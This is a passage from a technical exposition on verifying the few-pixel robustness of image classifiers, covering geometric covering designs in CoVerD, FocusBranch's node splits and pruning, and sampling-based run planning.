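$$b = \frac{(q^{m+1}-1)(q^{m}-1)\cdots(q^{m-t+2}-1)}{(q^{t}-1)(q^{t-1}-1)\cdots(q-1)}.$$

When m = t, each block is defined by a single equation and the formula reduces to b = v', so there are as many blocks as points. When m = t or t = 2, no covering with the same v', k' and t has fewer blocks.

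### Deleting the surplus points

No projective geometry has exactly 784 points, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, or 1,024, the number in a CIFAR-10 image. The geometry with q = 5 and m = 4 has 781 points, and the one with q = 2 and m = 9 has 1,023.

Even if the number of pixels matched the number of points exactly, there would be little choice of block size. An image of 364 pixels fits the geometry with q = 3 and m = 5, but at t = 5 each block has 121 points, a third of the image. GPUPoly could rarely prove so large a block safe. Affine geometries, a related family with $q^m$ points, do match the 1,024 pixels of CIFAR-10, but at t = 3 their blocks can only have 4 or 16 pixels.

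A larger geometry solves both problems. One can choose v of its v' points at random, assign one to each pixel, and delete the other points from every block. The shortened blocks still cover every set of t pixels, because the t corresponding points originally shared a block and none of them was deleted.

On the Fano plane, keeping the points 4 to 7 has the following effect:

| Original block | After deletion |
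|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | empty |
| {1, 4, 5} | {4, 5} |
| {1, 6, 7} | {6, 7} |
| {2, 4, 6} | {4, 6} |
| {2, 5, 7} | {5, 7} |
| {3, 4, 7} | {4, 7} |
| {3, 5, 6} | {5, 6} |

The four remaining points form six pairs, and each pair appears once. The verifier can skip any block with fewer than t pixels, including the empty block.

Keeping the points 1 to 4 instead gives the blocks {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {3, 4}, {1}, {2} and {3}. This is also a covering, but the block sizes now range from one to three.

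Gordon and colleagues used the same deletion to construct ordinary covering designs, in which all blocks must have the same size k. They therefore added points to the blocks that were too small and split those that were too large. CoVerD omits both steps because verification doesn't require equal blocks. Adding pixels to a small block would make it harder to prove safe, and splitting large blocks would multiply the number of blocks. At t = 5, for example, a block of 50 pixels would become at least six blocks of 46. CoVerD first tries to verify the large block whole with GPUPoly, and refines it only if the proof fails.

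The guarantee is deterministic even though the points are chosen at random, because every choice produces a complete covering. An unlucky choice can slow the verifier down without causing it to miss a subset.

### The mean and variance of the block sizes

Different choices of points lead to different block sizes, but the mean and variance of the sizes are always the same. For any v points kept from a projective geometry, the mean μ and variance σ² over all blocks, including empty ones, are

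$$\mu = \frac{v k'}{v'}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \mu\left(1 + \frac{(v-1)(k'-1)}{v'-1} - \mu\right) \le \mu.$$

The proof relies on the symmetry of the geometry. Every point lies in the same number of blocks, $r$, and every pair of points lies in the same number of blocks, $\lambda$. A family of equal-sized blocks with these two properties is a balanced incomplete block design.

Before the deletion, there are b blocks of k' points each. Adding up the block sizes counts each of the v' points r times, so $bk' = v'r$. Similarly, counting ordered pairs of distinct points within blocks gives $bk'(k'-1) = v'(v'-1)\lambda$.

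Now let $Z$ be the size of a block after the deletion. The v remaining points still lie in r blocks each, so the sizes add up to $vr$. Dividing by b gives the mean:

$$\mu = \frac{vr}{b} = \frac{vk'}{v'}.$$

The remaining pairs still lie in λ blocks each, so the sum of $Z(Z-1)$ over all blocks is $v(v-1)\lambda$. Dividing by b gives the average of $Z(Z-1)$:

$$\frac{v(v-1)\,k'(k'-1)}{v'(v'-1)} = \mu\,\frac{(v-1)(k'-1)}{v'-1}.$$

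The variance is this average plus μ minus μ², which is the theorem's formula. Since $(v-1)/(v'-1)$ is at most $v/v'$ and $k'-1$ is less than $k'$, the fraction in the brackets is at most μ. The bracket is therefore at most 1, so the variance is at most μ.

For the Fano plane with four points kept, the formulas give a mean of 4 × 3/7 = 12/7 and a variance of

$$\frac{12}{7}\left(1 + \frac{3 \cdot 2}{6} - \frac{12}{7}\right) = \frac{24}{49}.$$

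The points 4 to 7 give six blocks of two and one empty block, while the points 1 to 4 give one block of three, three of two and three of one. In both examples, the block sizes add up to 12 and their squares add up to 24.

A covering can have a small variance in block size and still contain a few very large blocks. In the geometry that CoVerD uses for t = 5, a single block has 88,741 points, more than enough to hold all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Choosing all 784 points from that block would make one block of the covering the entire image, yet the mean and variance of the block sizes would be the same as for any other choice.

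Random selection makes such an accident extremely unlikely. The block sizes roughly follow a bell curve with the mean and variance from the theorem. In one run at t = 4, the mean was 34.1 pixels and the standard deviation 5.7, and the largest of the 292,561 blocks had 62 pixels. The bell shape is an empirical observation, but CoVerD uses it only to predict which covering will be fastest, so the proof of robustness does not depend on it.

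### Five pixels on an MNIST image

The geometry with q = 17 and m = 5 shows what the method achieves at t = 5. It has

$$v' = \frac{17^6-1}{16} = 1{,}508{,}598 \quad\text{points and}\quad k' = \frac{17^5-1}{16} = 88{,}741 \quad\text{points per block.}$$

Since m = t, the number of blocks is also 1,508,598. Keeping 784 points reduces the mean block size to 784 × 88,741/1,508,598 = 46.1 pixels, with a variance of 43.4 and a standard deviation of 6.6. If the sizes follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of the blocks have between 33 and 59 pixels. About 1.5 million blocks replace 2.4 trillion five-pixel subsets, which is 1.6 million subsets per block.

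The blocks overlap very little. Five randomly chosen points of this geometry span five dimensions in 99.6 per cent of cases, and they then lie together in exactly one block. Nearly all other sets of five lie in 18 blocks. A subset of five pixels therefore lies in an average of 1.06 blocks, compared with about eight in a typical covering from Calzone's database, so a single difficult subset usually makes verification fail on one block of the first covering instead of about eight.

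Other primes give other block sizes. The table lists five geometries with m = 5 for a 784-pixel image and t = 5. For comparison, it shows the Schönheim bound for the mean block size, rounded up, and an estimate of the corresponding Calzone covering, based on its average of 8.44 times the bound:

| q | Mean block size | Blocks in the design | Schönheim bound | Estimated Calzone covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
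| 11 | 71.3 | 177,156 | 182,531 | 1.5 million |
| 13 | 60.3 | 402,234 | 420,327 | 3.5 million |
| 17 | 46.1 | 1,508,598 | 1,667,852 | 14 million |
| 19 | 41.3 | 2,613,660 | 2,934,270 | 25 million |
| 23 | 34.1 | 6,728,904 | 7,762,653 | 66 million |

The last three Calzone coverings would exceed its limit of ten million blocks. But Calzone offers a much finer choice of block sizes. In this family, CoVerD has no covering with a mean block size between 46.1 and 60.3 pixels, and larger values of m mostly add coverings with small blocks. The geometry with q = 16 would give a mean of 49 pixels. However, CoVerD uses only prime values of q, because multiplying matrices in the arithmetic needed for a power of a prime, such as 16, is too slow.

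In *Asymptotically optimal covering designs*, Gordon, Kuperberg and colleagues gave reason to expect such efficient coverings. They took random points in affine geometries, where each block is the solution set of one equation, and adjusted the shortened blocks to a common size. They proved that the resulting coverings are as efficient in the limit as those in Rödl's theorem. Their method also gives a practical way to compute the blocks, which Rödl's original proof does not.

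### Fewer blocks than the Schönheim bound

All five designs in the table have fewer blocks than the Schönheim bound. Across all designs for 784-pixel images with a mean block size of at least 10, the ratio of the number of blocks to the bound averages 0.92 at t = 4 and 0.85 at t = 5. Rounding the mean block size up before calculating the bound makes the bound smaller, so the comparison slightly understates CoVerD's advantage.

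This does not contradict the bound, which applies to coverings whose blocks have at most k pixels. The blocks of a covering verification design have about k pixels only on average, and the larger ones cover disproportionately many subsets. Two blocks of 46 pixels contain 2.7 million subsets of five pixels in total, while a block of 60 and a block of 32 contain 5.7 million. With q = 17, blocks cover on average about a quarter more subsets than a block of exactly 46 pixels.

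The argument for the bound stops applying at its first step when block sizes vary. If every block has 47 pixels, a block containing four given pixels has room for 43 others, so covering the remaining 780 pixels takes at least 780/43 ≈ 18.1 blocks, or 19 after rounding up. In the design with q = 17, four pixels typically lie together in only 18 blocks. These are enough because they have about 50 pixels each, which is more than average. A large block contains more groups of four than a small one, so any given group is more likely to lie in large blocks.

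GPUPoly is also least likely to prove the larger blocks safe, so the ratios of 0.92 and 0.85 measure only the number of first attempts, not the total work. But the reduction from the ratios of 4.04 and 8.44 for Calzone's stored coverings is so large that some additional refinements hardly matter.

### Generating the blocks one at a time

Storing the original geometry before deleting points from it would take a lot of memory. With q = 17 and m = 5, its blocks contain 134 billion entries in total, or 124 GB at one byte per entry. A simple list would need even more, because numbering 1.5 million points takes at least three bytes per entry.

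CoVerD never builds these blocks. The equations that define a block also determine which of the 784 remaining points belong to it, so the program only has to test those points:

1. Draw v points of the geometry at random and write them as the columns of a matrix $P$ with m + 1 rows. Column i belongs to pixel i.
2. Produce the next matrix $M$ of coefficients, with one row for each of the m − t + 1 equations.
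3. Calculate the product $MP$ in the arithmetic of the geometry.
4. Collect the pixels whose columns in the product contain only zeros. They form the next block.
5. Verify the block as Calzone would, then return to step 2.

Each block consists of the pixels whose points lie in the null space of one matrix $M$, which is the set of lists that $M$ turns into zeros. For q = 17 and m = 5, $M$ is a single row of six numbers. Finding a block takes 784 × 6 = 4,704 multiplications, and the program stores only the 4,704 entries of $P$ in memory instead of 134 billion.

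Different matrices can have the same null space. For example, doubling every coefficient of an equation does not change its solutions. To avoid generating a block twice, CoVerD uses only matrices in reduced row echelon form, because each null space has exactly one such matrix. For a single equation, this means the first nonzero coefficient must be 1. The six coefficients can then be chosen in $(17^6-1)/16$ ways, which again gives 1,508,598 blocks.

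The same numbering divides the work among several GPUs. With eight GPUs, the first takes matrices 0, 8, 16 and so on, the second takes 1, 9, 17 and so on, and each handles about 189,000 blocks. Each GPU has its own generator and needs no information about which blocks the others have finished. But they must all use the same matrix $P$, because combining blocks from different random selections might not give a complete covering.

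In this example, CoVerD could delete the surplus points first and store only the shortened blocks, which would take about 140 megabytes at two bytes per pixel. But at t = 6, the geometry with q = 17 and m = 6 has 25.6 million blocks, and the shortened versions would take 2.4 gigabytes. CoVerD also chooses among dozens of possible coverings for each image, so it would have to store many such lists. Generating the blocks during the run avoids this storage and removes the limit of ten million blocks. It also lets CoVerD handle a new image size immediately, whereas Calzone first needs new coverings in its database.

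For refinement, CoVerD still uses a database of coverings for sets of up to 200 pixels and values of t up to 6, with at most 500,000 blocks per covering. The later version with top-t bounds keeps the covering verification designs, and FocusBranch also uses them. Deng and colleagues report that these designs work better than ordinary covering designs for FocusBranch's first split when it has to cover all sets of three or more pixels.

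## Splitting the problem by which pixels are changed

A block in a covering is useful only if it contains all t pixels that the attacker changes, so coverings need many blocks. At t = 5, even the geometric designs need 1.5 million blocks of about 46 pixels for one MNIST image, and every block that fails verification adds more. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* describes a CoVerD run at t = 4 in which the first covering accounted for only 44 per cent of the 659,326 calls to GPUPoly, and refinements accounted for the rest. FocusBranch can instead require only some of the changed pixels, say two out of five, to lie in a given set, and let the attacker place the others anywhere in the image.

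### Nodes

Deng and colleagues call such a subproblem a node. It consists of a set $S$ of pixels and a level $l$, which is a whole number from 0 to t and no larger than the number of pixels in $S$. The node contains every image in the few-pixel ball that has at most t − l changed pixels outside $S$. If $T(x)$ is the set of pixels in which $x$ differs from the given image, the node is

$$B_t(\bar{x}; S, l) = \{\, x \in B_t(\bar{x}) : |T(x) \setminus S| \le t - l \,\}.$$

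The paper's example uses an eight-pixel image with t = 4, $S$ = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2. An attacker may change pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only 5 and 6 lie outside $S$, but not pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because 2, 4 and 5 all lie outside. An attacker who uses all t changes must therefore place at least l of them in $S$. Images with fewer changes can also belong to the node, such as one where only pixels 5 and 6 differ.

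At level 0, or at any level if $S$ is the whole image, the condition has no effect and the node is the whole few-pixel ball. At level $t$, all changed pixels must lie in $S$. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen solve this subproblem for each block in CoVerD, using top-$t$ bounds.

If $S$ has exactly l pixels, Deng and colleagues call the node concrete. The attacker may then change all of these l pixels and up to t − l others. If $S$ is larger than l, they call it a super node. For a 784-pixel image and t = 5, the concrete nodes compare as follows:

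| Level | Number of concrete nodes | Five-pixel subsets covered by each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.4 trillion |
| 1 | 784 | 15.5 billion |
| 2 | 306,936 | 79 million |
| 3 | 80,007,984 | 304,590 |
| 4 | 15.6 billion | 780 |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 1 |

Level 2 has a fifth as many pairs as the geometric covering has blocks, and each pair covers 58 times as many five-pixel subsets as a block of 46 pixels. But the proof for a pair has to allow for three further changes anywhere in the image, while the proof for a block only has to allow for changes within 46 known pixels. Which proof is easier depends on the network.

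### The bound for a node

The top-t bound needs only a small change to work on a node. Let $d_i \ge 0$ be the most that pixel $i$ can lower a linear function $g$, added up over the three channels if the image is in colour. The minimum of $g$ over the node then takes two selections:

1. Take the l pixels of $S$ with the largest $d_i$, and call them $P$.
2. Take the t − l pixels with the largest $d_i$ among all pixels not in $P$, and call them $Q$.

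$$\min_{x \in B_t(\bar{x}; S, l)} g(x) = g(\bar{x}) - \sum_{i \in P \cup Q} d_i.$$

The second selection includes the pixels of $S$ that the first did not pick. Leaving them out would underestimate the effect of changing more than $l$ pixels of $S$ and could produce a false proof.

To show that the formula is exact, we start with any permitted set of changed pixels that lowers $g$ as much as possible. If the set has fewer than t pixels, we can always add another, because either some pixel of $S$ is unused, or the set contains all of $S$ and fewer than t − l pixels outside it. Adding a pixel never raises $g$, since no $d_i$ is negative, so we can assume that the set has exactly t pixels and therefore at least l in $S$.

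Now suppose that a pixel $p$ of $P$ is missing from the set. The set then contains at most l − 1 pixels of $P$ but at least l pixels of $S$, so it contains a pixel of $S$ that is not in $P$. Replacing that pixel with $p$ keeps the number of pixels in $S$ the same and lowers $g$ at least as much. Repeating this replacement brings all of $P$ into the set. The condition on $S$ then holds whatever the other t − l pixels are, and the best choice for them is $Q$.

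In the eight-pixel example, suppose the pixels can lower $g$ by these amounts:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In $S$ | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| $d_i$ | 4 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The two strongest pixels of $S$ are 1 and 7, and the two strongest of the remaining six are 2 and 4. Together these four pixels lower $g$ by 26. Over the whole ball, the attacker would choose pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and lower $g$ by 30, but these four all lie outside $S$.

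The bound improves most when the pixels in $S$ have little effect on the network's output, because the attacker then wastes $l$ of the $t$ changes. For example, if $S$ consists of two background pixels in the corner of a digit image, the node at $t = 5$ may be only slightly harder to prove than the whole ball at $t = 3$.

FocusBranch uses this formula instead of the top-t formula at every layer. The resulting limits are valid only for images in the node, which is enough for that node's proof.

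### Two ways to split a node

If the bound for a super node is not positive, FocusBranch replaces $S$ with the blocks of a covering design and keeps the level. The only requirement is that every l-element subset of $S$ lies in at least one block. For $S$ = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2, the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} are enough because together they contain all six pairs.

Covering smaller subsets takes far fewer blocks. Covering all sets of four among 50 pixels with blocks of 25 takes at least 30 blocks, while the Schönheim bound for pairs is 6. The difference is larger for a whole image. The geometry with q = 17 and m = 3 covers all triples of an MNIST image with 5,220 blocks of 46 pixels on average, compared with 1.5 million for all sets of five. Each of the 5,220 nodes is harder to prove because the attacker can still change two more pixels anywhere. For levels 1 and 2, FocusBranch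 usually starts with all single pixels or all pairs instead of a covering.

A concrete node's set $S$ cannot shrink further. If the node's bound fails and its level is below t, FocusBranch creates a new node for each pixel outside $S$, adding that pixel to $S$ and raising the level by one. For example, the node with $S$ = {1, 3} and l = 2 splits into six nodes at level 3, with sets {1, 3, 2}, {1, 3, 4} and so on up to {1, 3, 8}. These nodes are also concrete, so a run first shrinks sets at its starting level and then only adds pixels. If the bound fails for a concrete node at level t, FocusBranch sends the node to the exact solver.

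Under either split, every image in the original node belongs to at least one of the new nodes. For any such image, the set $T$ of changed pixels has at most $t - l$ pixels outside $S$.

Suppose the split adds a pixel. If $T$ contains a pixel $v$ outside $S$, the new node for $S \cup \{v\}$ contains the image, because at most $t - l - 1$ pixels of $T$ lie outside $S \cup \{v\}$. If $T$ lies entirely inside $S$, every new node contains the image.

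The split by a covering also has two cases. If at least l pixels of $T$ lie in $S$, some block contains l of them, which leaves at most t − l changed pixels outside that block. If fewer than l pixels of $T$ lie in $S$, they can be padded with unchanged pixels of $S$ to make l, so some block contains all of them. The number of changed pixels outside that block then equals the number of changed pixels outside $S$.

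The splits do not add any images either. Shrinking $S$ at the same level only tightens the condition. When $S$ gains a pixel, the new node allows at most $t - l - 1$ changes outside the larger set, and so at most $t - l$ outside the old one. The new nodes together therefore contain exactly the images of the old node, so proving all of them safe proves the old node safe.

### Pruning across parents

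The new nodes overlap heavily, which lets FocusBranch drop some of them without calculating a bound. Splitting {1, 2} produces the concrete node for {1, 2, 3}, but so would splitting {1, 3} or {2, 3}. All of that node's images belong to each of these three parents. If any of the three is safe, {1, 2, 3} is also safe and FocusBranch can drop it. A set of l + 1 pixels therefore stays in the search only if all of its l-pixel subsets are still unproved.

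A small network shows how much this can save. Take three black pixels, t = 2 and the margin

$$m(x) = 2.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 - 1).$$

This is the network from the section on mixed-integer programs with a larger constant. Its lowest margin for two changed pixels is 0.3, so it is robust. Starting at level 0, the proof runs as follows:

1. The bound for the whole ball is −0.2, which proves nothing.
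2. The bounds for the single-pixel nodes are −0.2 for pixel 1, 0.3 for pixel 2 and 0.8 for pixel 3. Only pixel 1 remains.
3. Splitting pixel 1 would give the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The first has the safe parent {2} and the second has the safe parent {3}, so FocusBranch drops both and the proof is complete.

Pixel 2 passes because it has no effect on the second ReLU. If the attacker uses one change on it, the other change cannot switch that ReLU on, so the bound no longer needs the loose upper line that made it too weak for the whole ball.

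On a real image, the saving grows with the share of safe nodes. Suppose that 600 of the 784 single-pixel nodes of an MNIST image are safe. A pair remains only if both its pixels are among the other 184, which leaves

$$\binom{184}{2} = 16{,}836$$

of the 306,936 pairs, or 5.5 per cent. If FocusBranch dropped only the pairs with two safe parents, 127,236 would remain.

The number of triples that remain at the next level depends on how the unproved pairs are arranged as well as how many there are. Suppose 105 pairs are left. If they are all the pairs among 15 pixels, 455 triples remain. If they all share one pixel, no triples remain, because every triple contains a pair without that pixel, and that pair is safe.

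To avoid creating the same set several times, FocusBranch stores each set in increasing order and adds only pixels with a higher number than the last. It creates {1, 2, 3} only from {1, 2}, not from {1, 3} or {2, 3}. If {1, 2} is already safe, {1, 2, 3} is safe too, so FocusBranch does not create it. For each set it creates, it looks up the other parents in the list of unproved nodes. The list must be complete before this pruning, which is another reason FocusBranch finishes one level before it starts the next.

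### Excluding the skipped pixels

In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) had already used a split that adds one position at a time for a different problem, compressed sensing. The task is to reconstruct a list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Their networks take the measurements and predict which entries are non-zero, and the verifier must prove the prediction correct for every permitted list. The largest lists had 50 entries, five of them non-zero, which gives 2,118,760 possible sets of non-zero positions.

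For one network, Bunel and colleagues sampled 5,000 subproblems and found that the bounds were much tighter when few patterns remained. The obvious split, which makes a chosen entry non-zero in one subproblem and zero in the other, divides the patterns unevenly. The first subproblem has 211,876 patterns and the second has 1,906,884, or 90 per cent of the total, so ruling out a single entry achieves very little.

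They therefore go through the entries in a fixed order and split by which one is the next to be non-zero. In the first subproblem, entry 1 is non-zero. In the second, entry 1 is zero and entry 2 is non-zero, and in the third, entries 1 and 2 are zero and entry 3 is non-zero. Each subproblem splits again in the same way, fixing one more non-zero position each time. If the bound still fails once all five positions are known, the verifier halves the widest remaining range of values instead of calling a MILP solver. It also runs the network on a sample from every subproblem, so it may find a counterexample early. With this method, Bunel and colleagues fully verified all the networks in their main experiments.

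For images, setting a skipped entry to zero corresponds to keeping a skipped pixel at its original value. The subproblems then do not overlap, and the bounds become slightly tighter because the attacker can no longer change the skipped pixels. At t = 5, a single-pixel node with these exclusions covers on average a fifth as many five-pixel subsets as one without them.

Requiring earlier pixels to stay unchanged prevents pruning across parents. If pixels 1 and 2 must stay unchanged in the node for pixel 3, a proof for that node does not cover an attack on pixels 1 and 3. Only a proof for pixel 1 would cover it. In the three-pixel example, the verifier would still have to check {1, 2} and {1, 3}. In the example with 600 safe pixels, about 72,000 pairs would remain instead of 16,836, assuming the safe pixels are spread evenly through the order. The tighter bounds would probably prove more than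 600 pixels safe, but they would have to prove enough additional pixels safe to offset this fourfold increase.

FocusBranch leaves the skipped pixels free. A subset of five pixels then lies in five single-pixel nodes, and proving any one of those nodes safe covers the subset. Deng and colleagues also give a practical reason: if skipped pixels were excluded, every node below level t would need its own record of them, and would take more memory to store and more computation to bound. They do not test excluding the pixels. The best choice could differ between the two problems, since an MNIST image has about a million times as many five-pixel subsets as a list of 50 entries has patterns.

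### What each split contributes

Deng and colleagues measured the two splits separately by running restricted versions of FocusBranch on a fully connected digit classifier with 1,000 neurons. At t = 5, this network has 70 candidate images.

| Version | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| Both splits | 61 |
| Only adding pixels, always starting at level 0 | 49 |
| Only coverings, always starting at level 5 | 56 |

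The full version chooses the starting level for each image. Of its 61 proofs, 23 started below level 5 and 38 at level 5. Deng and colleagues picked the network for this balance, so it shows the benefit of having both splits more clearly than a network on which one split is nearly always better.

Adding the second split proves only five more images than using coverings alone. The version with only coverings uses, in principle, the same method as CoVerD with top-t bounds, yet CoVerD with those bounds proved only 31 of the 70 images. Most of FocusBranch's lead on this network must therefore come from the implementation, particularly from sending nodes to the GPU in large batches. The five-image gain may also be partly chance, because results varied between runs when Deng and colleagues switched off all parallel processing. FocusBranch proved 15 of these images in one run and 18 in another,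 while CoVerD with top-t bounds proved 18 and then 12.

The same experiment without parallel processing gives better evidence for the new split, because it covers all six fully connected networks and removes the advantage of batching. At t = 5 and t = 6 combined, FocusBranch proved 292 cases on these networks and CoVerD with top-t bounds proved 197. Where both succeeded, FocusBranch was 5.5 times faster. On the convolutional networks, FocusBranch proved fewer cases than CoVerD, 140 against 155.

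### Why convolutional networks stay at level t

FocusBranch started below level t in 1,372 of 1,599 proofs on fully connected networks, but in only 16 of 1,200 proofs on convolutional ones. Deng and colleagues attribute this difference to the same concentration of weight on a few pixels that loosens the top-t bound for convolutional networks. Below level t, at least one of the attacker's changes can go anywhere in the image, and the bound for each neuron assumes that it lands on one of the few pixels that matter to that neuron.

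The table extends the earlier comparison between a first-layer convolutional neuron, which reads nine pixels, and a fully connected one to nodes at higher levels. It gives the largest change at t = 5 as a share of the change that all of a neuron's pixels could cause together, if they all matter equally:

| Node | Convolutional neuron | Fully connected neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, whole ball | 56 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
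| Level 2, two pixels that the convolutional neuron does not read | 33 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| Level 5, random block of 46 pixels | 6 per cent on average | 0.6 per cent |

A random block of 46 pixels has a 58 per cent chance of containing none of the nine pixels that a convolutional neuron reads, in which case the neuron cannot change. At level 2, three free changes can move it by a third of its range, and the bound must allow for this in every such neuron at once. Confining all changes to one block is therefore worth the extra nodes.

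For the fully connected neuron in this example, the location of the changed pixels makes no difference. In real networks some pixels matter more than others, but a block of 46 still gives the attacker many influential pixels to choose from. Low levels cover the same subsets with far fewer nodes and often give bounds that are good enough.

Training also affects the choice of level. Five of the six fully connected networks were specially trained to resist few-pixel attacks, using training that Deng and colleagues could not apply to convolutional networks. On these five, 94 per cent of the proofs started below level t, compared with 38 per cent on the sixth, which had no such training. One of the five is a retrained version of the sixth, with the same 1,000 neurons, and its share was 69 per cent. The contrast between 1,372 and 16 therefore overstates the effect of architecture alone, though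 proofs started at low levels far more often even on the sixth network than on any convolutional one.

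## Planning the run by sampling and dynamic programming

The best block size and starting level depend on how often bound propagation succeeds, which varies from image to image. Calzone, CoVerD and FocusBranch therefore begin each run by testing random pixel sets. They use the results to predict how long each possible plan would take, and choose the fastest.

### Measuring success rates

In *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Calzone draws 400 random pixel sets of each size up to 99 and submits their box neighbourhoods to GPUPoly. For each size k, it records the share of sets that GPUPoly proves safe, $p_k$, and the average time per query, $\tau_k$. If the true success rate is 80 per cent, an estimate from 400 samples is typically off by about two percentage points.

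At t = 4, sampling the 96 set sizes from 4 to 99 takes 38,400 queries, about 14 per cent as many as a first covering of 280,000 blocks. CoVerD considers sets of up to 200 pixels, but draws fewer samples once ten sizes have produced no successful proof. FocusBranch tests up to 800 sets of each size at each level, which is practical because it sends them to the GPUs in batches.

### The cost of refining a set

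Let $N(k,k')$ be the number of blocks in a covering that splits k pixels into blocks of k' pixels, and let $F(k)$ be the expected time to refine a failed set of k pixels. Each new block takes one query, and if that query fails, the block needs refining too. The best choice of k' gives

$$F(k) = \min_{t \le k' < k} N(k,k')\,\big(\tau_{k'} + (1 - p_{k'})\,F(k')\big).$$

A set of t pixels cannot be refined, so $F(t)$ is the time of one call to the exact solver. Each $F(k)$ depends only on the values for smaller sizes, so dynamic programming can start at t and work upwards, storing every result. At t = 4, finding the best of the $2^{94}$ possible sequences of sizes from 99 pixels down to 4 takes 4,560 comparisons.

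The example below uses invented success rates and times for t = 4 and allows only five sizes. The number of blocks in each refinement is the Schönheim lower bound, so real refinements would take longer.

| Pixels | Success rate | Time per query | Best next size | Cost of refining | Expected cost per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 1 ms | – | – | 1 ms |
| 12 | 99.9% | 1 ms | 4 | 495 ms | 1.5 ms |
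| 25 | 98% | 1 ms | 12 | 51 ms | 2.0 ms |
| 50 | 80% | 2 ms | 25 | 60 ms | 14 ms |
| 99 | 2% | 3 ms | 50 | 395 ms | 390 ms |

For example, refining a 50-pixel set into 30 blocks of 25 takes 30 × 2.0 = 60 ms. A fifth of the 50-pixel sets need this, so the expected cost per set is 2 + 0.2 × 60 = 14 ms. Multiplying the cost per block by the estimated size of Calzone's first coverings gives the total:

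| First block size | Blocks | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.1 million | 171 minutes |
| 50 | 280,000 | 66 minutes |
| 99 | 19,000 | 123 minutes |

Blocks of 50, the middle size, work best. Blocks of 25 nearly always pass, but covering the image takes 18 times as many of them. Blocks of 99 nearly always fail and have to be refined. The failed queries take only about a minute, but the refinement produces some 520,000 blocks of 50, nearly twice as many as it takes to cover the image with blocks of 50 from the start.

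The recursion treats the parts of a failed block like random sets, which is often too optimistic. In the example, it predicts that on average 0.6 of the 30 smaller blocks will fail. But if the larger block failed because of four pixels that GPUPoly cannot prove safe, at least one of the 30 contains all four and must fail too.

### Predicting the cost of unequal blocks

Calzone's plan is a single decreasing list of sizes. CoVerD's first covering has blocks of many sizes, so CoVerD stores the best next size for every size that may occur. It also has to choose a geometry for the first covering. The theorem on the mean and variance of block sizes makes this possible without generating any blocks. CoVerD assumes that the sizes follow a bell curve with that mean and variance, and calculates

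$$b \sum_j \varphi(j)\,\big(\tau_j + (1-p_j)\,F(j)\big)$$

for each geometry, where b is its number of blocks and $\varphi(j)$ is the predicted share of blocks with j pixels. It then builds the covering with the lowest predicted cost.

The spread of sizes can change the choice. Suppose that a block of j pixels costs $1 + 2^{(j-36)/4}$ milliseconds, including refinement. This invented formula gives 2 ms for 36 pixels and 17 ms for 52. For three real geometries at t = 4, the predictions are:

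| q | Blocks | Mean size | Time if all blocks had the mean size | Time with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 137,561 | 41.3 | 8.0 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 23 | 292,561 | 34.1 | 8.4 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| 29 | 732,541 | 27.0 | 14.8 minutes | 16.0 minutes |

q = 23 is a better choice than q = 19 because the largest blocks for q = 19 take so long to process, even though q = 19 looks fastest by mean size alone.

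### Comparing starting levels

FocusBranch also has to choose a starting level l, the number of changed pixels that must lie in a node's pixel set. Deng and colleagues calculate a separate plan for each level from 0 to t. At every level, the verifier can start with all sets of l pixels, and when l is at least 3 it can also start with a geometric covering. Dynamic programming then calculates how much computation it takes to shrink the sets, using success rates measured at that level.

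If nodes remain unproved at the starting level, FocusBranch has to add pixels and continue at higher levels. To predict this cost, it estimates the number of sets that pruning will leave at each later level l as

$$\binom{v}{l}(1 - p_{l-1})^2,$$

rounded up, where $p_{l-1}$ is here the success rate of concrete nodes one level below. In the earlier example where 600 of 784 single-pixel nodes were safe, the formula predicts 16,907 remaining pairs, close to the true 16,836. It is less reliable for triples. If 105 pairs are unproved, it predicts 10 remaining triples, while the true number is 455 if the pairs connect 15 pixels and zero if they all share one pixel. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is inaccurate but find that it works in practice.

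At t = 5, starting with all pairs means checking 306,936 nodes, while the geometric covering with q = 17 has 1.5 million blocks. If 1 per cent of the pairs fail, about 8,000 triples must also be checked, and starting with pairs is clearly faster. If 20 per cent fail, 3.2 million triples must be checked, and the covering is faster. The two methods take equally long at a failure rate of about 12 per cent, assuming that all nodes take the same time and that every triple and every block passes.

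Proofs start below level t less often as t grows. On the fully connected network with 1,000 neurons that Deng and colleagues used to compare the two splits, 88 of 89 proofs started below level t at t = 3, 62 of 80 at t = 4, 23 of 61 at t = 5 and 6 of 29 at t = 6. This is probably because each increase in t gives the attacker another change that a low-level node does not confine.

Sometimes the chosen level is enough to complete the proof. On the network with 512 neurons, all 90 proofs at t = 3 started below level 3, and 69 finished without adding a pixel. If the predicted time is more than twice the limit, FocusBranch skips the image and counts it as timed out.

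### When every sampled set passes

Planning errors slow the verifier but cannot cause a false proof, because it discards a set only when a proof covers it, regardless of the sampled success rates. At worst, a bad plan causes a timeout on an image that a better plan would have verified.

Such errors are likely when unsafe or hard-to-prove sets are rare. If 0.1 per cent of blocks fail, a sample of 800 has a 45 per cent chance of containing none of them, even though about 1,500 blocks in a covering of 1.5 million will fail. Sampling will almost never find a single difficult set of five pixels, because a random block of 46 pixels contains it with a probability of about one in 1.8 million.

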